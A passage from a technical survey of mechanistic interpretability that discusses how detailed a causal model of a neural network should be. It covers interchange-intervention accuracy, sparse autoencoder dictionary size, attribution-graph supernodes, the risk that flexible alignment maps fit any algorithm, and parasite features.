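| Candidate model | Intermediate variables tested | Rule for answering yes | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
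|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | It is, and the price is also below the upper bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | One variable for each bound | Both comparisons come out true | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | The midpoint of the two bounds | The price is within half the bracket's length of the midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
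| Bracket Identity | The two bounds together, as an interval | The price lies in the interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four models solve the task perfectly, so their ordinary answers are not enough to distinguish them. For each model, the experimenters ran Boundless DAS at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price onwards. They used three random seeds and kept the best result.

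The two boundary models remained candidates because their IIA was at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy. Alpaca's accuracy is roughly the highest IIA one can expect from a causal model that never makes Alpaca's mistakes, although a swap occasionally corrects an error and raises the score. Midpoint Distance and Bracket Identity scored only 0.10 and 0.12 above a random rotation. The boundary models scored well at a few tokens and layers and near the random baseline elsewhere, whereas the other two had middling scores almost everywhere.

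The two surviving models describe the same algorithm at different levels of detail. Left Boundary is Left and Right Boundary without the variable for the upper bound, just as the six-variable circuit in the same-or-different task lacks B2. The coarser model scored slightly higher, 0.90 against 0.86, but the difference may reflect little about how Alpaca works, since the paper suggests that aligning two variables at once is harder. The experiment therefore gave good evidence against the two rejected algorithms but hardly any about how detailed the right one should be.

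It also could not test a model that nobody had proposed. For instance, the four models did not include Right Boundary, the obvious counterpart of Left Boundary. The paper acknowledges this limit of starting from hypotheses.

### Features and the size of the dictionary

The other route begins with variables that come from the network. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for better ones. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x and turns it into a longer list of numbers f(x), most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up fixed directions, one for each non-zero number. If x̂ is the rebuilt vector, training minimises

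‖x − x̂‖² + λ S( f(x) ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each entry in the list is a feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts on which it is active. The dictionary size is the number of entries.

A larger dictionary usually makes finer distinctions by replacing one feature with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In an example from 2023, one feature was active on base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. A larger autoencoder had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting is not the only change that comes with a larger dictionary, so not every small dictionary is just a coarser version of a larger one.

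In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B. Their first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new feature has to replace old ones.

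Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the features by how closely their directions matched. In the GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the next smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", where the smaller autoencoder reconstructed activations noticeably less well. This suggests that the smaller autoencoder lacked the information entirely, rather than representing it with a broader feature. Reconstruction error also fell with every doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.14 at 98,304, with no sign of a natural stopping point.

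Stitching also found features in larger dictionaries that each resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement even though it contains no new information.

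Their other method, the meta-SAE, tests for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. They applied one with 2,304 entries to a dictionary of 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given a breakdown and five possible features, it picked the right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The breakdowns are far from complete, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

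A larger dictionary can split a feature, add one that was missing, or fuse several into one. Splitting and adding make a candidate model finer. Fusing is harder to classify as finer or coarser, because the nine-feature dictionary has more variables than the six-feature one, but a model built from it has no variable for "blue" that one could intervene on separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and see which suits the task. They offer no way to predict the right size in advance, and their evidence comes from only two language models.

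Both routes can also be applied to the same task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines indirect object identification with sparse features, partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the sentences wrong. The model's accuracy in that paper was 79.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3 per cent, but their measure counts only which of the two names scores higher. A model like the three-step algorithm gives the right name for every ordinary sentence, so it cannot explain the failures. Features may do better, since researchers don't have to guess in advance what goes wrong.

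### Grouping features into supernodes

A causal model has to show how features affect one another, which a list of features leaves out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, adds these connections. It replaces parts of the network's computation with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another. A graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after the researchers remove its least influential parts.

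To make an attribution graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues merge features by hand into groups called supernodes. In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the network completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts. They become one supernode because only the word's initial D matters here and all three contribute to the same later features.

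This is much like the causal partition, which merges states that have the same effect on the chosen output. A supernode is also specific to a prompt, because the differences between the three features might well matter if the task were to copy the word with its original capital letters. A graph of supernodes is therefore coarse in two ways, since it merges variables and covers only one input.

Ameisen and colleagues merge features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or have similar connections, depending on what they want to show. They generally want the merged features to strengthen one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

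*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) objects to this manual step, calling it "ontological scaffolding" because people supply the categories that make the graph intelligible. Researchers may impose a concept on the network and later report it as a discovery. This is a fair worry about the labels. Interventions partly address it, because the effect of suppressing a group doesn't depend on what researchers call it. Ameisen and colleagues run such tests, and the results mostly agree with their graphs. The tests don't show whether a different grouping of the same features would also have passed.

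Their arithmetic example shows what an overly broad group would hide. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features deal with the approximate size of the sum and others with its last digit. Suppressing the features for numbers that end in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the tens digit survived and the last digit did not. A model with one supernode for "the sum" has no way to predict this. (Nor is the finer account perfect. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.)

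### Automating and testing the groups

Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours, and several groups have since tried to automate the work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons by function. For each neuron and prompt, it measures how much every input token contributes to the neuron and how much the neuron contributes to every likely output. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both. The clusters should group neurons with similar functions, be of roughly similar size, and not mix neurons that push the output in opposite directions. K-means, a standard clustering method, violated the last requirement in 14.4 per cent of neuron pairs when it made 16 clusters, compared with 0.1 per cent for ADAG's method.

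They tested the result on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The usual account has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Normally "Austin" had a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off a cluster for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. Both results fit the two-step account, but the label "Dallas Texas" suggests that the first cluster mixes the city with the state. The handmade supernodes keep the two separate, as a causal model must if it is to predict what happens when only the state changes.

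Arora and colleagues' method groups neurons into clusters automatically, but they still set the level of detail by choosing the number of clusters by hand. They used 64 for the capitals and 20 for a study of a prompt that gets Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Twenty were enough to find a cluster that affects this behaviour. Suppressing that cluster, which is active on the word "pills", raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent.

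A language model can also make that choice. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and ask it to form supernodes, or groups of features. It groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest, and finally merges or drops groups. The instructions tell it to merge two groups if keeping them apart would not change how a reader understands the reasoning, but to keep any distinction that explains why the network preferred one output. It must also keep features that represent a concept separate from those that promote saying it. For the Dallas question, the neighbouring states might become a single group, while Texas keeps its own.

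One of their rules, which is also good advice for people, is that the language model should create two narrow groups rather than one vague group in the first pass, because merging groups in a later pass is easier than recovering a lost distinction.

On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the procedure found a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the other three cases, it missed features that were in the graph, and in the third, the graph contained none. Suppressing the supernodes it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. But for arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier studies had found. Patel and colleagues point out that their procedure ignores where each feature sits in the network and how features affect one another.

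The automatic supernodes were also compared with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model was given a supernode's description and ten features, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the supernode. It succeeded 66.6 per cent of the time for human supernodes and 93.4 per cent for automatic ones. But this test measures how easily a supernode can be recognised from its description, which doesn't show how detailed the model should be. Without the final merging pass, there were 11.1 supernodes per graph instead of 8.3, yet the success rate was almost the same, at 92.3 per cent.

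A causal test is more informative if it has a suitable control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, then tries to swap one entity for another by suppressing the features labelled with the first and amplifying those labelled with the second. As a control, it does the same with features chosen only for their influence in the graph, up to the same total influence. This comparison lets a researcher check whether grouping by concept contributes anything, since a successful swap alone might show only that the features were influential.

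### Writing down a coarser and a finer rival

Every candidate model, however it was produced, needs rivals at similar levels of detail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis and looking for evidence at the adjacent levels. For example, if a single neuron seems to carry a variable, researchers should check whether the surrounding population carries it too. They add that researchers need not search every possible level.

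A sensible minimum is one coarser and one finer rival for each candidate model. Dropping a variable, merging two variables or merging some of a variable's values gives a coarser model. Splitting a group of features, or replacing a yes-or-no variable with the quantity behind it, gives a finer one. The next step, before running any interventions, is to list those for which the models predict different outputs. Each entry has to specify the part of the network, the base input and the source input.

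The Left and Right Boundary model of price tagging assigns one part of the network to the lower bound. In this model, that part records whether the price is above the bound. In a coarser candidate, the same part records only whether the price is inside the bracket, and the answer copies that value. In a finer candidate, it records how many dollars the price is above the lower bound, and later layers compare this number with the length of the bracket. In each row of the table, the base run receives this part's value from the source run.

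| Base input | Source input | Coarser rival | Candidate | Finer rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00, bracket 3.00 to 9.00 | 5.00, bracket 1.00 to 4.00 | no | yes | yes |
| 3.00, bracket 2.00 to 5.00 | 6.00, bracket 1.00 to 8.00 | yes | yes | no |
| 4.00, bracket 2.00 to 6.00 | 3.00, bracket 5.00 to 9.00 | no | no | no |

The first row distinguishes the candidate from the coarser rival. The base price is too low and the source price is too high, so both ordinary answers are no. The candidate combines "above the lower bound" from the source with "below the upper bound" from the base and predicts yes. In the second row, both ordinary answers are yes, but the finer rival predicts no because the source price is 5 dollars above its lower bound and the base bracket is only 3 dollars long. The last row doesn't help choose between the models. IIA over random pairs averages all three kinds of swap,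 so models that disagree on a few swaps can have similar scores.

Left Boundary, the other surviving model of Alpaca, would match the candidate in every row. The two differ only over the part of the network assigned to the upper bound, about which Left Boundary makes no prediction. If swaps there have the predicted effect, they support the more detailed model without refuting the coarser one. Sometimes the list stays empty, as it does for the same-or-different circuit and its rival with a three-valued B1. A researcher who cares only about the network's answer then has no experiment that can distinguish the two models, but one who also cares about its confidence may still find one.

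Comparing the candidates also depends on testing them all on the same part of the network. The Alpaca experiment searched separately for the part that best fit each candidate, so its four scores came from different interventions. Separate searches are a reasonable way to find out whether a model fits anywhere in the network, but for deciding between two models at adjacent levels of detail, it is better to choose one part first and then test what it contains.

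## Limiting how freely a model may be fitted to the network

Comparing two models on the same part of the network is fair only if the researcher also uses the same kind of alignment map for both, because a more flexible map lets almost any model reach a higher score. The map re-expresses a layer's activations, and it can be as simple as a rotation or as flexible as a neural network that runs in both directions.

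*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows how the choice of map can decide a comparison. The experimenters trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task and fitted two models to it, the one with both equality variables and the coarser one with only the first. For both models, IIA fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but was close to perfect in every layer with a flexible non-linear map.

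Suppose a researcher studies the third layer and tests the coarser model with a rotation and the finer one with the non-linear map. The finer model fits better, so the second comparison looks like a necessary part of the explanation. If the researcher swaps the maps, the coarser model fits better, although the network hasn't changed. Using the non-linear map for both models doesn't help either, because then they fit equally well.

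### Why every model fits if the map is unrestricted

The tie is not peculiar to this task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map gives the algorithm a perfect IIA. The conditions are:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
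2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron to itself, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
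5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Large language models probably come close to meeting all five conditions. The paper proves that transformers, the type of network behind these models, meet the condition about lost information with probability 1 when their weights are random and they compute with unlimited precision.

The hand-built network for the same-or-different task loses information, so some models cannot be fitted to it. The inputs 0,0,0,0 and 1,1,0,0 both set its first hidden layer to zeros. Suppose a model copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. If the base is 0,0,0,0, this model predicts "no" after a swap from 1,1,0,0 and "yes" after a swap from 0,0,0,0. But both swaps put the same numbers into the network, so it has to give the same answer each time,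 and no map of that layer can make the model fit.

When a layer gives every input different activations, the proof builds a lookup table into the map. If the sixteen inputs of the binary task are numbered from 1 to 16, the map can turn the layer's activations on input 7 into the triple (7, 7, 7), and likewise for the other inputs. The first coordinate stands for B1, the second for B2, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so when the first coordinate is 7, B1 can be read by looking up whether the first pair of input 7 matches.

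Swapping B1 from input 3 into a run on input 7 produces (3, 7, 7). No ordinary input gives this triple, so we can still choose which activations it corresponds to. We can also work out the circuit's answer from the triple, since it shows that B1 comes from input 3 and B2 from input 7. If the answer is yes, we pair the triple with activations that make the rest of the network output yes. We do the same for all 4,080 mixed triples. The map stays invertible as long as no two triples share activations. This is always possible because a small enough change to the activations leaves the network's answer unchanged, so infinitely many settings lead to each answer.

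The full proof applies the same method layer by layer and allows for infinite lists of inputs. After a swap, the map does all the comparing, and the later layers only have to turn hand-picked activations into an answer. The construction works for any number of variables the network has room for. An unrestricted map therefore gives a perfect score to the coarse model, the fine model and every model in between, including models of steps the network never carries out.

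### Fitting models to networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but finding it might be impractical. Experiments in the same paper tested whether it could be found in practice, using three kinds of map. The identity map uses the neurons as they are, and a search picks the best ones for each variable. The linear map is a rotation of the kind DAS learns. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which had ten layers in the main experiment.

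For the same-or-different task, each object was a list of four numbers, and the trained network was right more than 99 per cent of the time. The experimenters tested the two equality models and the model that copies the first object. The identity map generally gave the lowest scores for the equality models. The model that copies the first object stayed near chance (50 per cent) under all three maps. Follow-up tests suggested that the layers contained the first object but that the reversible network was too small to make use of it. A low score can therefore also result from the limits of the map.

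The experimenters then fitted the model with two equality variables to an untrained network with random weights. With the most complex map, IIA was over 80 per cent. A random network can't compare pairs, but its activations still carry information about the input, and some lead the network to output yes and others no. A flexible map can learn the rest of the computation. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high IIA too.

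The results for indirect object identification are more extreme. The experimenters fitted the name-order model to the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learn this task. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the fit was perfect for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models, which cannot do the task, could also be aligned after training, though less well than before it. The paper suggests that late in training their activations bunch together in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract. All of these networks violate the fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem does not apply.

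Rotations gave more believable results. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but the eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout, even before that point. The score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* leans towards linear maps on this evidence but states that it has no formal justification for the preference.

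Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss a property that the network encodes, while a complex one may learn to compute the property itself. Researchers never agreed on a limit for the complexity of probes, and they haven't agreed on one for alignment maps either.

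### Rocks, programs and neural networks

Philosophers met the same difficulty decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if a physical object runs a program whenever its states can be paired with the program's states, then nearly everything runs every program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If these can be paired in order with the states of any program, from first to last, then by this loose standard the rock has run that program.

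David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the standard leaves out causation. In his account, a computation's state has several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object. The parts must also influence one another as the components do, including in situations that never came up. The pairing for the rock covers only what happened on one afternoon, so it gives no reason to think the rock would have gone through the right states if the program had started with a different input.

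Interchange interventions already include most of what Chalmers asked for. Each variable has its own coordinates, and every swap tests what would have happened if one variable had been different. The theorem about alignment maps shows that a network can pass all of these tests for an algorithm it doesn't seem to use. Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation therefore treats the theorem as a stronger version of the older argument. The weak point seems to be what counts as a part. Chalmers's requirement is hard to meet if the parts are fixed in advance, but an unrestricted alignment map lets the researcher define the parts so that the network meets it.

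Geiger and colleagues accept the consequence. They say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some re-expression of its activations. They are willing to allow any re-expression because they take causal explanation to be about control and answering what-if questions. The strange maps fully meet that standard, because they let us set each variable separately and get the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues even suggest that the proof could serve as a recipe for controlling networks.

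They deny that every implementation is an explanation. Almost everyone wants to understand a network beyond the inputs already tested, including what it will do on new inputs, after further training, or in a task that nobody has fully defined. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with any of this.

This position is reasonable, but it leaves the word "implements" with little meaning. The earlier relabelling turns the circuit with D1 and D2, where D2 computes the answer from all four inputs, into the one with two comparisons. Setting B1 to 0 under that relabelling requires fixing D1 at 0 and replacing D2's mechanism with one that compares only the second pair and reverses the result. The experimenter has then built the separate second comparison that they were supposed to find in the network. One may call this an implementation, but it is a poor reason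 to include B2 in an explanation.

Geiger and colleagues also point out that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to find in the experiments. That is true for the model that copies the first object, but the maps for the equality models and the name-order model were easy enough to find. The difficulty of finding maps therefore does little on its own to limit how freely a model can be fitted.

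The usual limit is to allow only linear maps. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use information that a linear map can read. But linear maps miss anything a network stores in another way. For example, some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, but they expect the right limit to depend on the kind of system and task.

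### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a layer and make them look like one causal variable. The first, a discriminative direction, separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The second, a steering direction, changes the output when someone pushes the activations far enough along it. If the network uses a variable, the variable's values on ordinary inputs should correspond to its effects on the output. In a parasite feature, the map takes the values from the discriminative direction and the effects from the steering direction.

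Their example is a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent language model follows this rule. We can add to such a model a neuron, g, that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another coordinate, s, controls the verb, producing "is" when negative and "are" when positive. If every subject is singular, we can suppose that s is always −0.5. We then rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is (g + s)/√2, and copy its value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man.

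| Run | g | s | (g + s)/√2 | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.06 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | are |

The two sentences differ only in g, which affects nothing. But the rotated coordinate mixes g with s, so the swap changes s by half of that difference, and the verb changes. The opposite swap, from the man to the woman, lowers s to −1.5 and leaves the verb singular. Both results agree with the made-up rule.

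Real language models have no such added neuron, but they have directions that separate inputs by properties the model doesn't use for the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has both kinds of direction and the inputs form tight enough clusters. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for the made-up rule in Pythia 1B. Their maps rotated the whole layer and then applied an invertible linear function to two of the new coordinates, so they were only slightly more flexible than rotations. With these maps, swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the odds of a singular versus a plural verb. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

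To see what the map had done, the experimenters moved sentences to many points in the two-dimensional space it had found and recorded how the output changed at each point. Masculine and feminine sentences were separated along one diagonal, but the verb changed along the other. When they repeated this for ordinary number agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. This test therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though the swaps had the intended effect in both.

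Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation, and it would fail any check against the model's ordinary output, which is "is" after "the woman". The second case is more worrying because the variable is plausible. Someone who adds 27 and 64 by hand adds the final digits, gets 11, and carries 1 to the tens. A causal model of addition may therefore include a carry variable, which is 1 if the final digits add up to more than 9. If we take its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, and put it into the run on 27 + 64, the answer should drop from 91 to 81.

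Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99 per cent of such sums right, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues made the swaps work, most reliably at layer 20. The two-dimensional picture again had the shape of a parasite feature. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry could not do.

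They also removed the two-dimensional subspace from the layer, and accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13. The drop of 0.3 points is a little larger than chance would suggest, but far smaller than the carry model predicts. If all pairs of final digits are equally common, 45 per cent of sums need a carry, so a network that had lost its only record of the carry should get roughly half of the sums wrong.

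Sutter and colleagues call the small drop strong evidence rather than proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Llama may also represent the carry in a non-linear way that neither kind of map can find. Still, a researcher comparing models of addition with and without a carry variable would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which of two very similar classes of map they used, and with the more flexible class they would have added detail for the wrong reason.

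Whether a parasite feature is a failure depends on what the model is for. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues used the term "interpretability illusion" for a special case in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output and the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that such a result can still be useful for prediction and control. That is fair if someone only wants to change the verb or the tens digit, but if the model is supposed to show which steps the network takes, it gets them wrong.

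### Many perfect fits with plain neurons

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that several models can fit perfectly even if we also give up rotations and assign variables only to neurons as they are. The experiment used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

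The experimenters searched in two directions. In the first search, they started with the network and found 85 circuits, or parts of it that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted. They then listed the ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate that fits its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In the second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They counted only alignments that had perfect IIA and were not contained in another such alignment. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

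| | Starting from the network | Starting from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What the search counts | Readings of circuits that compute XOR by themselves | Perfect alignments of a given algorithm |
| XOR network with three units per layer | 45,543 | 159, from two algorithms |
| Median with two units per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with five units per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The bottom two rows come from a larger experiment with many networks and several logic gates. None of these networks had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect alignment. The circuit counts are underestimates because the experimenters left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

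The large numbers partly reflect how the experimenters counted. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two, and so does one algorithm that fits in two places, so there may be fewer than 45,543 different algorithms. But two different algorithms with a perfect IIA are enough to show that a perfect score doesn't identify the right one, even when the map cannot be the cause. Two models with different steps may thus both fit perfectly at the same level of detail.

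These are toy networks, and larger ones might contain fewer circuits that reproduce their behaviour. The only evidence on this comes from a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 such circuits.

More demanding tasks did reduce the problem. The number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates a network had to compute at once rose from one to four, with no clear change beyond that. A network that has to compute more has less spare capacity, so fewer explanations can fit it by accident. This is a reason to test causal models on networks that do more than the one task under study, although computing four logic gates is much simpler than what a language model does.

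*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* leaves open whether an explanation has to be unique. If people only want to predict or control a network, several accounts may be equally good. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. But if people want to know whether the network has a particular intermediate step, and only some of the tied models include it, the tie doesn't answer their question.

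### Rules for a fair comparison

Researchers can't remove all of this uncertainty, but they can keep it from deciding how detailed a model should be.

1. **Choose the class of maps before fitting anything.** Plain neurons and rotations are the usual options, and the choice should come with a reason, such as evidence that the network stores this kind of information linearly. If a model fails with rotations, a researcher may try a more flexible class, but should then report both results and refit the rival models as well.

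2. **Keep the class the same at every level of detail.** The other settings matter too: in the original DAS experiment, the same model scored higher when its variables got more dimensions. The layer, the number of dimensions per variable, the training pairs and the number of attempts should therefore be the same for the coarse model and the fine one.

3. **Fit every model to an untrained network of the same design.** A random rotation, as in the Alpaca experiment, gives only the score of a map that nobody has fitted. An untrained network gives the score that fitting can achieve without any help from training. For the name-order model in Pythia, the eight-layer map scored about the same before and after training, so its perfect score is no evidence for the model. Each level of detail needs its own control, because some models are harder to fit than others for reasons that have nothing to do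 with training. It is also worth fitting a nonsensical rule, like the one about gender and verbs, to the trained network. If the nonsense fits as well as the serious candidate, the class of maps is too flexible.

4. **Remove the subspace that the map has found.** The model should predict beforehand how much this will hurt, as the carry variable does for sums. The comparison should be with random subspaces of the same size in the same layer. A large drop supports the variable, but it can also occur if the subspace carries something else that the task needs. If the drop is small, the researcher should check for backup components before giving up the variable.

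A model that passes these checks can still fail on inputs not used in the fitting. In the Pythia experiments, a map trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names, so testing on new inputs is a further check.

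## Recognising a model that is too coarse

Fair fitting rules don't help against a model that contains too little. Such a model may be empty, so that no intervention on the network could show it to be wrong. Or it may merge states that have different effects, so that setting one of its variables doesn't determine what the network will do. An empty model often gets a perfect score. Merging such states usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but the drop is easy to overlook in an average.

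### Models that no intervention could refute

The trivial model links inputs to outputs with no intermediate variables. For the same-or-different task, it is a table with sixteen rows. An input on which the network gives a different answer would refute it. But if the table is right, no intervention inside the network can refute it, because the model has no variable for the intervention to correspond to. A model whose only step is "sort the list" has the same problem, since it fits every network that sorts lists, whatever method the network uses.

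The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that the content of a theory lies in what it rules out. A forecast that it will either rain or stay dry tomorrow is certainly true, but it has no content because it rules out nothing. The trivial model rules out some outputs, so it has content as a description of the network's behaviour, but it has none as a description of the steps between input and output.

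*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable, to concern the network itself and not the software around it, to refer to things that really exist in the network, and to trace causes step by step. The paper distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate states to match the network's. The trivial model is fully behaviourally faithful, but its explanatory faithfulness can't be checked because it has no intermediate states to compare with the network's.

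Vague claims about real parts of a network can be almost as uninformative. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats an older warning by Leavitt and Morcos against explanations that only redescribe behaviour. The paper argues that a claim meant to help repair a network should name a stable causal unit, predict the effects of intervening on it, and state what would count as failure. "This feature is involved in refusals" falls well short of that standard because almost any change in refusals would fit it. "Doubling this feature makes the network refuse at least half of these requests" is much better because it would be false if the network refused fewer than half.

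### A variable that only holds the answer

Adding an intermediate variable doesn't always help. Suppose a model of the same-or-different task has one intermediate variable, V, which holds the final answer, and the output copies V. In the hand-built network, we can align V with the whole second hidden layer. The network computes the output, Y, from this layer alone, so replacing the layer's values with those from a source input always produces the source's answer, as the model predicts, and IIA is 100 per cent. Aligning V with the whole first hidden layer would also give 100 per cent, because all information about the input passes through that layer.

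In larger networks, V fits any part from which later layers read the answer. Every network that solves a task has such a part, even if it comes just before the output. Comparing against an untrained network doesn't reveal the problem either, because the trained network does hold the answer in that part.

Sutter and colleagues distinguish a feature's input side, which is the function that sets its value, from its output side, which is its effect on the output. For V, the output side is a plain copy and the input side is the entire task, so the model represents all the computation that needs explaining as a single arrow.

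*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows how little a test of such a variable can distinguish. The paper trains GPT-2 further to concentrate a behaviour in a circuit, then compares the result with a frozen circuit of matched accuracy and with the unmodified network. For indirect object identification, it aligns the output variable with the Name Mover Heads and an intermediate variable with the S-Inhibition Heads that feed them, using 200 prompt pairs for each of three random seeds.

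| Variable swapped | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit | Unmodified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (Name Mover Heads) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Intermediate (S-Inhibition Heads) | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |

The second row shows large differences in how well the intermediate step fits, although all three appear to follow Wang and colleagues' algorithm almost perfectly from the first row alone.

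### Counting informative interventions

We can measure a causal model's content by counting the swaps for which it predicts a change. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "counterfactual label" for the output that the high-level model predicts after a swap. A swap is informative if this label differs from the network's answer on the unaltered base input. On all other swaps, a part of the network that has no effect on the output will pass the test, because the model predicts no change.

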